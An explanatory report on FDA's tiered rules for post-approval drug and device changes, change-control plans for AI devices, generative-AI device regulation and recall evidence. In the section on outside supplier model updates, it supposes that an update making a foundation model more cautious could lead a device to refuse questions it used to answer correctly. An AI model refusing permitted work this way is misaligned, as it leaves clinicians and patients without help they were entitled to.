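The special supplement is the device equivalent of the CBE-0 and covers much the same changes. RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, reports that FDA regards it as a narrow exception to the prior approval requirement. It is a little slower than the drug version because FDA expects the company to wait for confirmation that the change qualifies. An older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations required only that FDA acknowledge receiving the supplement.

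The 30-day notice resembles the CBE-30, but it is only for manufacturing procedures and methods. If FDA finds a notice inadequate, it tells the company what else to provide. If an inadequate notice already contains enough data for a supplement, FDA converts it into a 135-day supplement, and the company has to wait for approval. A new factory doesn't qualify for a 30-day notice. If a move affects the safety or effectiveness of the finished device, the company normally needs a 180-day supplement, and FDA may inspect the site first. In its 1995 tablet guidance, FDA asked only for a CBE supplement when a company moved an unchanged process to another campus.

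The periodic report, usually annual, covers changes such as editorial corrections to the label. FDA can also allow companies to use it for other types of change that would normally need a supplement. After reading a report, the agency may tell the company that one of the changes required a supplement or a 30-day notice, according to RAPS. The company can leave trivial changes, such as a new label color, out of the report. It can also document minor manufacturing changes, such as combining two sets of factory instructions into one, in its own files.

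### One threshold compared with a ladder

The two systems can treat the same change very differently.

| Change | 510(k) device | PMA device |
|---|---|---|
| Use for a new disease | New 510(k) | Panel-track supplement, if it needs substantial clinical data |
| New warning that doesn't alter the device's risks | Letter to file | Special supplement |
| Manufacturing method with a small effect on safety | Letter to file | 30-day notice |
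| Manufacturing method that could significantly affect safety | New 510(k) | 30-day notice |

In the last row, the riskier type of device may have the shorter wait. A PMA manufacturer can use its new method after 30 days if FDA doesn't object, while a 510(k) manufacturer has to wait for clearance. This makes some sense because FDA has more to compare a PMA manufacturer's new method with. It reviews the manufacturer's production methods as part of the original approval and receives reports from it every year, but typically clears a 510(k) device without inspecting the factory.

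The larger difference is in the changes that a company considers too small to file. AdvaMed (2023), a trade group for device makers, lists an annual report among the filings for PMA devices but marks periodic reporting as "not applicable" to novel devices that follow the 510(k) process after their first authorization. FDA therefore has no regular opportunity to notice that a 510(k) manufacturer has misjudged a change, and would mainly learn of the error through an inspection, the next 510(k) or reports of problems.

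The single threshold also makes borderline decisions more consequential. A 510(k) manufacturer that is unsure about a new plastic must either file and wait for clearance or write a letter to file that FDA may never read. Even for well-understood changes that qualify for faster review, the wait is usually about 30 days. The easier choice therefore leaves FDA uninformed. A PMA manufacturer can use a 30-day notice to tell FDA about a borderline manufacturing change without a long delay, so it has less reason to persuade itself that the change doesn't matter.

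The single threshold is easier to defend for low-risk devices. FDA clears far more devices through 510(k)s than it approves through PMAs, and requiring a yearly report on each one would create a lot of paperwork about minor changes, such as those to resistors and logos. Having several tiers also gives companies more ways to choose the wrong one. FDA says that a significant number of PMA submissions were filed as the wrong type and that it had to reprocess them, which delayed its review.

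## Can a change be approved before it is made?

FDA can approve a plan for a change before the company makes it. The company describes what it expects to change, which tests it will run and what results would count as a pass. If FDA approves the plan and the changed product later passes, the company can go ahead with a lighter filing than usual, or with none.

These pre-agreed change protocols take three forms, two for drugs and one for devices.

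| Form | What the company submits | What the regulator approves | What the company may do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability protocol (US drugs) | Tests, studies and pass marks for a specified type of manufacturing change | The protocol, in the original application or through a PAS | Report the change in a lower category than usual |
| Post-approval change management protocol (drugs, under ICH Q12) | The planned change, the studies, the pass marks and a proposed reporting category | The protocol, including the category | Report the change in the agreed category |
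| Predetermined change control plan, or PCCP (US devices) | The planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks | The plan, together with the device | Make the change without a new submission and record it internally |

### Protocols for drugs

In the United States, paragraph (e) of FDA's rule on drug changes lets a company submit a protocol for a specified type of manufacturing change (eCFR). The protocol sets out the tests, studies and acceptance criteria that would show that the change does not harm the drug. Approval of the protocol may justify a lower reporting category for the change, because following the protocol reduces the risk. FDA's final guidance, *Comparability Protocols for Postapproval Changes to the Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Information* (2022), covers brand-name drugs, generics and biologics. Eglovitch (2022) reported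 in *Comparability protocols* that the guidance allows protocols for a change in the supplier of an active ingredient.

Suppose a tablet maker expects to lose its only supplier of an active ingredient within a few years. Another supplier may make the ingredient by a different method and leave different impurities in it, so the switch would normally require a PAS. The company could file a protocol now that sets a limit for each impurity, requires the new tablets to dissolve like the old ones, and calls for three months of stability data. FDA might agree that a CBE-30 will be enough if the new ingredient passes. When the old supplier closes, the company runs the tests, files the results and can ship the new tablets 30 days later unless FDA objects. Without the protocol, it might wait four months or more for approval.

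The company still has to get the protocol approved, which requires a PAS if the protocol was not in the original application. But FDA can review it while the old supplier is still delivering. The company gains more if it can use the protocol several times, and it wastes the effort if it never makes the change.

Amending an approved protocol also requires a PAS. Otherwise, a company whose new ingredient exceeded an impurity limit could raise the limit so that the ingredient passed.

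The European Union introduced its version of the change protocol through guidelines published in 2010, and ICH later included it in Q12, according to EMA's *Questions and answers on post approval change management protocols (PACMP)*. PDA, an association of drug manufacturing specialists, describes two steps. First, the regulator reviews the protocol. Later, the company runs the studies and, if the results meet the criteria, reports the change in the category agreed at the first step. If they don't, ICH expects the company to follow the ordinary rules.

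One protocol can cover several related changes, but they must all concern chemistry, manufacturing and controls, according to the *Reference Document on Post-Approval Change Management Protocols (PACMPs)* (2020) from EFPIA, the trade group for drug companies in Europe. A company therefore can't use such a protocol to get advance permission for a new use or a weaker warning.

### Plans for devices

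Under the ordinary device rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new 510(k) or, for a PMA device, usually a supplement. This especially burdens makers of devices that contain AI, because they can often improve a device by retraining its software on additional examples. A manufacturer that retrained its device every six months might need a new 510(k) each time.

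FDA proposed the PCCP in a 2019 discussion paper. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress authorized them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change consistent with a plan FDA has cleared or approved. FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labeling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended.

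Section 515C isn't limited to AI, but FDA wrote its main guidance for AI devices. It finalized *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) in December 2024 and issued the current version (2025) the following August. The current version keeps the three-part plan and, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), also contains a decision flowchart and example scenarios. The details and examples below come from the 2024 version, which also has a flowchart and scenarios.

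FDA authorizes a plan only as part of a decision on the device itself. A manufacturer can't introduce one through a filing that doesn't require an FDA decision, such as the 30-day notice for PMA devices. If FDA and the manufacturer can't agree on the plan, FDA may still authorize the device once the manufacturer withdraws it from the submission.

The manufacturer's quality system matters because the manufacturer's own staff will judge whether each change passes. FDA must refuse a plan in a PMA if the manufacturing doesn't meet the agency's quality rules. For a 510(k), FDA may withhold clearance if the failure to meet those rules could present a serious risk to health.

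### The three parts of a PCCP

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer should state how often it expects to update the device and whether every copy will change in the same way, since some devices might adapt to the patients of each hospital. It should also state whether a person or the software will apply each update. FDA will consider automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them.

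Suitable changes include retraining for better accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of patients the device already serves. The plan can't change the device's intended use.

FDA illustrates the limits of an approved plan with software that analyzes photographs of skin lesions to help primary care providers with diagnosis. The plan allows the manufacturer to extend the software to smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. It does not cover a heat-sensing camera. It also does not cover a version for patients, because it does not address the risks of giving them the results directly.

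The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

- how the manufacturer will collect and manage data;
- how it will retrain the software;
- how it will evaluate performance;
- how it will release the update and tell users.

The manufacturer must keep its test data away from the people and software doing the training, because a model trained on the test cases will score higher on them than it would on new cases. FDA also prefers that the test data come from different hospitals or clinics than the training data. The manufacturer sets the pass marks and statistical tests in advance, and compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent previous version. The protocol should also explain how the manufacturer will watch for problems after the update, and FDA suggests considering a plan to return to the previous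 version.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients, and explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks. The manufacturer also has to consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Suppose the skin software's plan allowed both new smartphones and retraining. Each change might be safe alone, but a model retrained only on pictures from the old camera could do worse on the new phones.

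### Retraining a patient monitor

FDA's first example is software for intensive care units. It receives signals such as heart activity, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer has an authorized plan to retrain the software on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms.

The plan requires the false alarm rate to fall significantly and the software's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, to stay within a set margin of the original device's. FDA uses letters in place of figures, but if the original device detected 90% of episodes and the margin were 3 percentage points, the software would have to detect at least 87%.

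| Outcome of retraining | Status | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms fall significantly. Sensitivity is 89.5%, and the test is large enough to rule out a drop of more than 3 points | Inside the plan | Releases the update, revises the label, informs users and records the change |
| False alarms fall significantly. Sensitivity is 88%, and the test can't rule out a drop of 5 points | Failed test | Records the failure and doesn't release the update |
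| The software can now also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to add this to the stated uses | Outside the plan | Makes a new submission |

In the second row, the measured drop is only 2 points, which is less than the margin, but the version still fails because the true drop could be larger than the margin.

A manufacturer may repeat a failed test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the specifics of the plan. A corrupted data file might qualify. Without this restriction, the manufacturer could keep testing until a bad version passed by luck. If a version that should fail has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

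The plan contains no method for testing the predictions in the third outcome and no pass mark for them, even though that outcome might seem like good news. If the software predicts trouble, doctors might also treat a patient who is still stable, which is a different use of the device from responding to an alarm.

The margin is always measured from the original device, so small losses can't add up unnoticed over several updates. FDA applies the same principle to tablet ingredients and to ordinary 510(k) changes.

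A planned change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In another of FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but can't follow the protocol and has to judge the results against a different reference standard (the method of establishing the correct answer). The manufacturer then needs a new submission. FDA would generally consider a device that departs from its plan "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell and allows the agency to seek a seizure or an injunction.

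### Changes to the plan

FDA expects a manufacturer to make a new submission for almost any change to the plan itself, preferably with a tracked-changes copy. The plan replaces FDA's review of individual updates, so a manufacturer that could rewrite it alone would have no outside check on those updates. (An AI developer that agreed in advance how it could revise its safety framework would face the same problem.)

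Under Section 515C, a 510(k) applicant that compares its device with one that has a PCCP must use the version FDA authorized, before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later 510(k). This prevents a series of updates that FDA never examined individually from becoming the standard for other manufacturers.

In its next submission, the manufacturer should summarize the updates it has made under the plan. FDA doesn't intend to review again whether those updates were adequate, but it needs to understand how the device now performs. The label should include a statement that the device has a PCCP, and FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements.

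### Why generative AI is harder to plan for

A PCCP works best when a manufacturer can list its changes and attach a test to each one. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a request, makes both tasks harder. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It included 26 questions, and FDA accepted comments until 19 October. The paper is not draft or final guidance. FDA did not propose any policy change in it or address whether the ideas would require new legal powers.

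FDA's earlier work on AI dealt largely with predictive or adaptive systems, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The patient monitor is typical because it answers one question from a few kinds of data. A generative device may accept almost any question and answer the same one differently each time. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the manufacturer can alter the device's behavior by changing the model, the standing instructions, the documents it consults or the filters on its answers. One new sentence in the instructions might affect answers on hundreds of medical topics, and the manufacturer can't write a separate test for each.

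FDA is considering an approach in which the manufacturer would test the finished device on general abilities, such as recognizing an emergency, calculating a dose or expressing uncertainty, and then confirm its performance in more realistic clinical settings. Examiners assess doctors in a similar way, without testing them on every case they might meet. After a change, the manufacturer could test the same abilities again. A plan based on this approach could cover many more changes than the patient monitor's plan, but the manufacturer would know less about how each change affected any particular answer.

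The tests may also become less reliable. If a model's training data includes the questions from a public test, its score can rise without any improvement in its medical ability. FDA acknowledged this problem, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objected that FDA did not discuss how manufacturers should write design requirements for a device with varied outputs. Manufacturers normally derive their pass marks from these requirements, so Lenz argued that this question should come before the discussion of how to test.

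### When an outside supplier changes the model

Many generative devices run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained and can update. The device manufacturer may not choose an update, test it or even know about it. An update that makes the model more cautious, for example, could lead a device to refuse questions that it used to answer correctly. A drug company would face a similar problem if its supplier changed an ingredient without telling the company.

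FDA holds the manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device, no matter who built the model. FDA asked how manufacturers should detect and respond to model updates, and Covington lists contracts and technical controls among the possible methods. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies develop such devices, advises them to negotiate a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes. In 2024, Innolitics asked FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect an unannounced change. A nightly test would limit how long a change went unnoticed, but it could only detect changes in the abilities it measured.

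FDA also suggested a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would confidentially give the agency information about its model, such as the source of its training data and any commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. FDA would not be authorizing the model for any medical use, and manufacturers would still have to show that their devices were safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). FDA recognized that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A developer with millions of other customers may not want to do the extra work for a few device manufacturers.

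The possible controls on changes range from documentation in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. Arnold & Porter reports that FDA named predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as one way to handle changes that a manufacturer can anticipate. How strict the control is could depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash would be low risk, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose would be high risk. But FDA hasn't specified which controls would apply at each level of risk, so the maker of an insulin adviser can't yet tell how FDA would treat a new set of instructions for its model.

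Prior authorization would be hard to apply to an outside supplier's model update. It works only if the manufacturer can keep using the old model while FDA reviews the new one. If the supplier has already retired the old model, the manufacturer must either switch off the device or run a version that FDA hasn't reviewed.

### More monitoring in return for less certainty

The FDA asked whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about the benefits and risks of a generative AI device if the manufacturer monitored it more closely after sale. The manufacturer could repeat its original tests periodically, have clinicians review a sample of the device's answers in actual use, or watch for a gradual decline in performance.

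Innolitics called this the most important idea in the paper and planned to file a comment. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of a device in one group of patients, months before launch, whereas monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest, since the change would save its clients money before they had any sales. But its argument is good for a device whose underlying model changes every few months, because a study of an old version is less and less informative about the current one.

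Monitoring finds errors only after patients have encountered them. Suppose a device gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 uses, and clinicians review a random 1% of its answers. On average, they would see their first dangerous answer after a million uses, by which time the device would have given about 100. Reviewers could find such answers sooner by concentrating on high-risk conversations. Even so, monitoring is a better substitute for testing when errors are common and mild than when they are rare and severe.

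FDA may also be unwilling to make the trade. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, pointed out that an earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to make up for some uncertainty about effectiveness, but that the agency had been reluctant to accept this in practice. FDA might need new legal powers for some of the monitoring. Its quality rules would probably need updating too, because they require a manufacturer to recheck a released device when its design changes, and a generative device's performance can drift without a distinct design change.

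Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington. After the 2019 paper on AI devices, FDA published an action plan in 2021 and its key guidance only years later. In the meantime, it developed its policy through decisions on individual devices. It has already made one such decision on a device with a language model, according to Innolitics. In December 2025, it cleared an UpDoc product in which the model handles the conversation but a fixed protocol operates underneath, with a clinician supervising. If the model's developer updates the model, the device may talk to patients differently, but the protocol should stay the same.

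## How well have the tiers worked?

For high-risk devices, the tiers mostly sort changes as FDA intended. Nearly all the design changes that companies report need FDA's approval first, while most manufacturing changes need only 30 days' notice. But FDA has approved changes that later harmed patients, and at least one widely used redesign reached hospitals without FDA's review. The evidence on drugs is thinner, and much of it comes from industry.

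If the system works well, regulators review risky changes, safe changes avoid delay, and companies classify their changes correctly. For devices with premarket approval (PMA), researchers can partly check whether risky changes are reviewed, because FDA publishes a database of PMA supplements. Correct classification is the hardest to check, because a change that a company wrongly failed to report won't be in any database.

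### Fifty supplements for each heart implant

*FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) covers the pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and related heart devices that FDA approved from 1979 through 2012, under 77 original PMAs and 5,829 supplements. Each original had a median of 50 supplements, and companies used originals as the basis for new versions for a median of 15 years. The device's design changed in 37% of the supplements.

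The researchers then looked more closely at 180-day supplements, which often involve significant design changes. FDA approved 64 of these from 2010 through 2012, and 15 of them (23%) included new clinical data. For the other 49, FDA judged the changed device safe and effective without new evidence from patients.

The 23% figure covers one type of supplement over three years, so it doesn't apply to all 5,829 supplements. It also doesn't show that FDA reviewed the other 49 badly, because some changes are better tested in a laboratory than in patients. For example, an engineer can learn more about a new battery connector by bending it 100,000 times than by implanting it in 100 people.

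The researchers also warned in Healio's *Many cardiac implantable device models approved without new clinical data* (2014) that minor design changes can add up to a substantial one. FDA usually guards against this by measuring each change from a fixed baseline, such as a tablet's approved target formula. With PMA supplements, the baseline moves each time FDA approves a change. After 50 approvals, the device that doctors implant may have little in common with the one tested in the original trials, even if FDA reviewed every step.

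### Sprint Fidelis, a change that FDA reviewed

An implantable defibrillator detects dangerous heart rhythms and stops them with an electric shock, sent to the heart through a thin wire called a lead. In 2004 FDA approved a new lead from Medtronic, the Sprint Fidelis. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) notes that the lead was approved through a 180-day supplement to the application for a device from the 1990s. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Medtronic Sprint Fidelis Lead* (2007) lists that application as P920015, where "92" means 1992.

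Medtronic therefore submitted the change under the prior approval tier, where significant design changes belong, and waited for FDA's decision. But a company doesn't have to supply clinical data with a 180-day supplement.

The new lead was prone to fracture. According to FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Sprint Fidelis Cardiac Leads*, a fracture could make the defibrillator give unnecessary shocks or stop it from working. Dhruva and Redberg (2012), in *Medical Device Regulation*, write that three years passed before anyone recognized the problem, and that independent cardiologists did so before FDA or Medtronic. Medtronic suspended distribution on 15 October 2007. By then doctors had implanted about 268,000 leads worldwide, including 172,000 in the United States.

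*Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance*, a meta-analysis of observational studies, found that Sprint Fidelis leads failed about eight times as often as leads that manufacturers had not recalled.

The number of deaths is less certain. By March 2009, FDA's database held 107 reports alleging that the lead had caused or contributed to a death. Most came from relatives or lawyers, who supplied little supporting data. A panel of physicians working with Medtronic had reviewed 89 of the reports. According to Medtronic's *Sprint Fidelis® Model 6949 Lead Performance* (2009), the panel identified 13 deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely factor. Four of the 13 were associated with surgery to remove the lead.

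For most patients, the panel considered preventive surgery more dangerous than leaving the lead in place. Medtronic could stop selling the lead, but it could not safely take back most of those already implanted. This is a strong reason to review changes to implants in advance, and it makes a mistake in that review especially harmful.

Clinical data might not have revealed the fault. Suppose a good lead fails in 0.3% of patients a year and a bad one in 2.4%, eight times as many. If a company tested the bad lead in 200 patients for six months, it would expect 2.4 failures (200 × 2.4% × 0.5) and would have about a 30% chance of seeing one or none. A good lead could easily produce the same result. The company would need a larger or longer study to tell the two apart reliably, or FDA would need to find out quickly how the lead performed after approval. Rome and colleagues, as well as Dhruva and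 Redberg, emphasized better monitoring after approval.

The Riata defibrillator leads were another such case. St. Jude Medical recalled them in 2011 because of high failure rates, according to Dubin and colleagues. FDA had approved them through a real-time supplement, the route for minor design changes.

### Do devices that change more often fail more often?

Dubin and colleagues carried out the main follow-up to the 2014 study. They took all 373 devices that received an original PMA from 2008 through 2019, in every medical specialty, and traced the 10,776 supplements FDA approved for them by the end of 2021.

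| Filing | General tier | Number approved | Share of total | Number that changed the design or components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel-track supplement | Prior approval | 132 | 1.2% | 18 |
| 180-day supplement | Prior approval | 1,801 | 16.7% | 614 |
| Real-time supplement | Prior approval | 1,239 | 11.5% | 997 |
| Special supplement | Notify first | 354 | 3.3% | 5 |
| 30-day notice | Notify first | 7,250 | 67.3% | 1 |

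(The 30-day notices include some that FDA converted into 135-day supplements, for which the company has to wait. Changes listed only in periodic reports do not appear.)

About 71% of the filings were in the notify-first tier, and almost all of these concerned manufacturing. Of the 1,635 design changes, 1,629 were in the prior approval tier. So among the changes that companies reported, the system separated the types FDA considers riskier from the rest.

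The depth of FDA's review is more open to question. Companies submitted just 18 design changes, about 1%, through the panel-track supplement, the only type that requires clinical data. They submitted 61% through the real-time supplement, which implies that they and FDA considered most design changes minor. Yet design was the most common cause of recalls. FDA attributed 29% of all recalls of these devices to design, and 53.5% of Class 1 recalls, the most serious type.

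Companies recalled 97 of the 373 devices (26%) at least once. Dubin and colleagues found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of a Class 1 recall. Their model used the square root of the running total of supplements, so the exact increase per supplement is somewhat uncertain.

The researchers acknowledge that the link does not show that the changes caused the recalls. Manufacturers have more reasons to modify a widely used device and more opportunities to discover its faults. A company may also file supplements to fix a problem that later leads to a recall. In addition, a change to sterilization equipment adds as much to the count of supplements as a redesigned heart valve does.

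FDA's public records rarely show whether a particular change led to a recall. In 2010, for example, FDA approved a design change to the "pump end bend relief region" of the HeartMate II heart pump. In 2012 the pump had a Class 1 recall because bend reliefs, which keep a tube from kinking, were coming loose. FDA's database doesn't show whether the change and the recall were connected.

Dubin and colleagues found no separate link between panel-track supplements and recalls after accounting for the total number of supplements. They suggested that clinical data might offer some protection. This evidence is weak because there were only 132 panel-track supplements, and the trials behind such supplements are often flawed. Outsourcing-Pharma's *High-risk of issues in high-risk device trials, say researchers* (2017) reported on a review of 83 clinical studies that supported 78 panel-track supplements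 approved from 2006 through 2015. Of those studies, 45% were randomized and 30% were blinded.

Another group studied the most serious recalls of heart devices from 2013 through 2022. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Most recalled cardiovascular devices gained FDA approval*, the recalls affected 157 devices, 28.7% of which came through the PMA route. Supplements accounted for 55.6% of those PMA devices, or about 25. Companies file many more supplements than original applications, so one would expect supplements to account for many of the recalled devices even if they were as safe as original approvals.

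FDA's reviews of original applications also miss faults. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a study of 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that FDA approved through original PMAs from 2014 through 2023. The researchers counted 68 recalls by July 2025, equal to 35.2% of the devices. Original PMAs get FDA's fullest review, so a stricter review of each supplement would probably still leave many failures undetected.

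Recall figures can support either side of the argument about device regulation. Dhruva and Redberg describe one analysis in which 78% of the devices in FDA's high-risk recalls had not been considered high risk when FDA let them onto the market, or had been exempt from review. People affiliated with device companies analyzed the same recalls and reported that 99.5% of submissions had not led to one. The first figure is a percentage of recalled devices, while the second is a percentage of all submissions. Neither can show how many failures different tiers would have prevented.

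### The Olympus duodenoscope, a change that FDA did not review

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth to examine and treat the bile duct and pancreas. A small lever at its tip, called the elevator, steers instruments. Hospitals clean and disinfect the tube after each patient, but crevices in the elevator can hold bacteria.

In 2010 Olympus began selling a redesigned model, the TJF-Q180V, in the United States. It had a sealed channel for the wire that moves the elevator, while older models had an open channel that staff had to flush. Olympus had no 510(k) clearance for the sealed version.

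Senate staff found that closed-channel duodenoscopes were linked to at least 25 incidents of antibiotic-resistant infection that sickened at least 250 patients worldwide between 2012 and spring 2015. The true number of incidents may be higher, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* (2016).

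In March 2014, FDA told Olympus that it had to submit a 510(k) because the agency had never cleared the closed-channel model, according to Medthority's *Modified TJF-Q180V duodenoscope receives 510(k)approval* (2016). FDA received the submission on 3 November 2014 and cleared a modified version on 15 January 2016, according to its clearance record (2016). Hospitals kept using the uncleared model during the review, which took more than 14 months.

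After the clearance, Olympus (2016) announced that it would replace the elevator mechanism in existing duodenoscopes, starting in early February. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Evis Exera II Duodenovideoscope Olympus TJFQ180V* (2016) reports 4,436 affected devices.

Olympus sold the redesign without clearance, patients caught dangerous infections from duodenoscopes of this general type, and FDA cleared the device only with changes meant to reduce the risk. It is less clear how much the sealed channel contributed to the infections. Older duodenoscopes also have an elevator that is hard to clean, and they too have spread infections. The Senate staff's count covers closed-channel duodenoscopes as a group, so it does not isolate the effect of Olympus's change. Some infections may also have resulted from how hospitals cleaned the devices, although a design that busy staff can't clean reliably is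 itself a defect.

Nobody can know whether an earlier filing would have prevented the infections. When FDA reviewed the duodenoscope, it already knew about the outbreaks and had good reason to examine the elevator closely. In 2010 its reviewers might have accepted the sealed channel as an improvement, since it seemed to remove a part that staff had to clean. But Olympus would have had to defend the new design to outside experts before selling it, and FDA would have known from the start that hospitals were using a different device.

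FDA recorded the cause of this recall as "No Marketing Application", which describes the legal violation, even though the repair replaced a mechanical part. A researcher who used FDA's cause categories to count design failures would miss it.

Olympus and a former senior executive later pleaded guilty to federal charges, and in 2018 the company agreed to pay $85 million. The charges were for failing to file required infection reports and continuing to sell the duodenoscopes despite that failure, according to the Justice Department's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Admit Distributing Endoscopes*. The case was not about the missing 510(k), so it is weak evidence of how severely the government punishes a company for misjudging a change.

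### Do safe changes to drugs avoid delay?

In 2014, as the number of manufacturing supplements for drugs kept rising, FDA moved some low-risk changes into annual reports. It chose them by examining the types of change in supplements companies had already filed, Outsourcing-Pharma reported. Companies still had to keep the batch records and test data in case FDA asked for them.

FDA's decision shows that the tiers can be adjusted with experience. It also means that companies had been filing supplements for changes that FDA did not think it needed to see so soon. FDA's announcement did not give the number of supplements in each category, so we can't tell from it how much waiting the decision saved. The rise in supplements also doesn't prove that companies were over-reporting, since the number of supplements will tend to grow with the number of approved drugs.

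Industry estimates of delay are much higher. Getting even a simple manufacturing change approved worldwide could take more than five years, according to a 2020 article from ISPE, the association of pharmaceutical engineers. The article gives an example from the drug company GSK of a laboratory that needed at least ten years to introduce one test method. It adds that companies may abandon more complex improvements if the regulatory burden outweighs the benefits.

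These figures come from people who would benefit from lighter regulation, but the basic problem is believable. GSK's example averages about 36 licences in each of 176 countries. Until every regulator agrees to the change, the laboratory may have to run the old method for some countries and the new one for others.

We can learn little from these estimates about FDA's own tiers, however. A company waits 30 days after filing a CBE-30, and FDA aims to decide on most prior approval supplements for brand-name drugs within four months. Most of a five-year delay must therefore come from the number of regulators and the differences between their rules. If FDA let the company report the new test method in its annual report, the company would save at most a few months in one of 176 countries.

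Improvements that companies abandon are also hard to count. If a manufacturer keeps an old process because changing it would take too long, patients may receive a slightly worse drug, and regulators will have no record of the better one.

ICH Q12 was meant to reduce these delays by letting companies agree with regulators on which details are binding. FDA began testing the idea in a pilot program in 2019. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Readies ICH Q12 Implementation Guidance, Learns Lessons From Pilot*, FDA official Mahesh Ramanadham shared some of the lessons before the agency issued its draft guidance in May 2021.

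FDA could learn from the pilot how to review such lists, but much less about whether they work. To learn that, it would need to follow the products for years, count the changes companies made without a filing, and check how many went wrong. Only about two years passed between the start of the pilot and the draft guidance, so a manufacturer that agreed on a list in 2020 might not have replaced its mixer by then.

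### Who checks the company's choice of category?

FDA can check a company's choice of tier as soon as the company files a supplement. If the company uses an annual report, FDA checks the choice after the change has been made. If the company writes only a letter to file for a 510(k) device, FDA may never check it.

FDA's check doesn't always settle whether the company chose correctly. In a commentary on the 2023 recall study, Hope Caughron and Sanket Dhruva pointed out that nearly half of the changes to what orthopedic PMA devices are used for did not go through panel-track supplements. According to Citeline's *Study: Recall Risk Tied To Device Modifications*, they urged FDA to make sure companies use the right type of supplement. Some of these changes may have been too small to need substantial clinical data, in which case a lighter filing was correct. If the others needed such data, FDA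 allowed companies to use the wrong type of supplement.

Drug companies have asked for more certainty about which manufacturing changes belong in annual reports. FDA issued final guidance on this for certain biological products in December 2021. *FDA issues final guidance on CMC postapproval changes for annual reports* (Eglovitch, 2021) reported that Novartis wanted FDA to tell companies within 60 days if it disagreed with their choice of category. The trade group BIO suggested 30 days. FDA refused to set a deadline and said only that it "generally intends" to notify the company of the correct category.

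Suppose a company moves an impurity test to another laboratory and lists the change in its annual report 13 months later. If FDA objects six months after that, the company will have been selling product tested there for 19 months. Under BIO's proposal, FDA would have to object by the 14th month, so the company could correct its mistake sooner. Patients would also benefit if the new laboratory was failing to detect impurities.

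But FDA would have to read every annual report within a month, including long lists of changes that almost never matter. It would have less time for supplements, where it can still stop a bad change before patients receive the product. Companies would also treat silence as agreement, so they could take a change as approved when a busy reviewer had only overlooked it. FDA's refusal is therefore defensible, although a company that has misjudged a change in good faith may not find out for a long time.

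Inspections are the main check on changes that companies don't report, and they have uncovered important unreported changes at drug companies. If a violation is serious, FDA can send a warning letter, which it usually publishes, and can later seek a seizure or an injunction. These penalties give companies a reason to classify changes honestly, but they depend on an inspector choosing the right file and recognizing the error.

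The number of warning letters doesn't measure how often companies misclassify changes, because it also depends on how many factories FDA visits and how closely inspectors look. A year with few letters could mean that companies classified their changes well or that FDA visited few factories.

The studies of PMA devices have the same gap, because they count only supplements that companies filed and FDA approved. A device with few supplements may have changed very little, or its manufacturer may have documented changes internally that it should have submitted to FDA. In the duodenoscope case, an unreported change stayed in use for years, but one case can't establish how common such changes are.

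FDA could estimate the error rate by asking a random sample of manufacturers for their letters to file. Reviewers would read each description of a change without seeing the company's conclusion, then decide whether the change needed a 510(k). The estimate would still leave out changes that a company never wrote down.

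## Who must be told today when an AI developer changes its safety framework?

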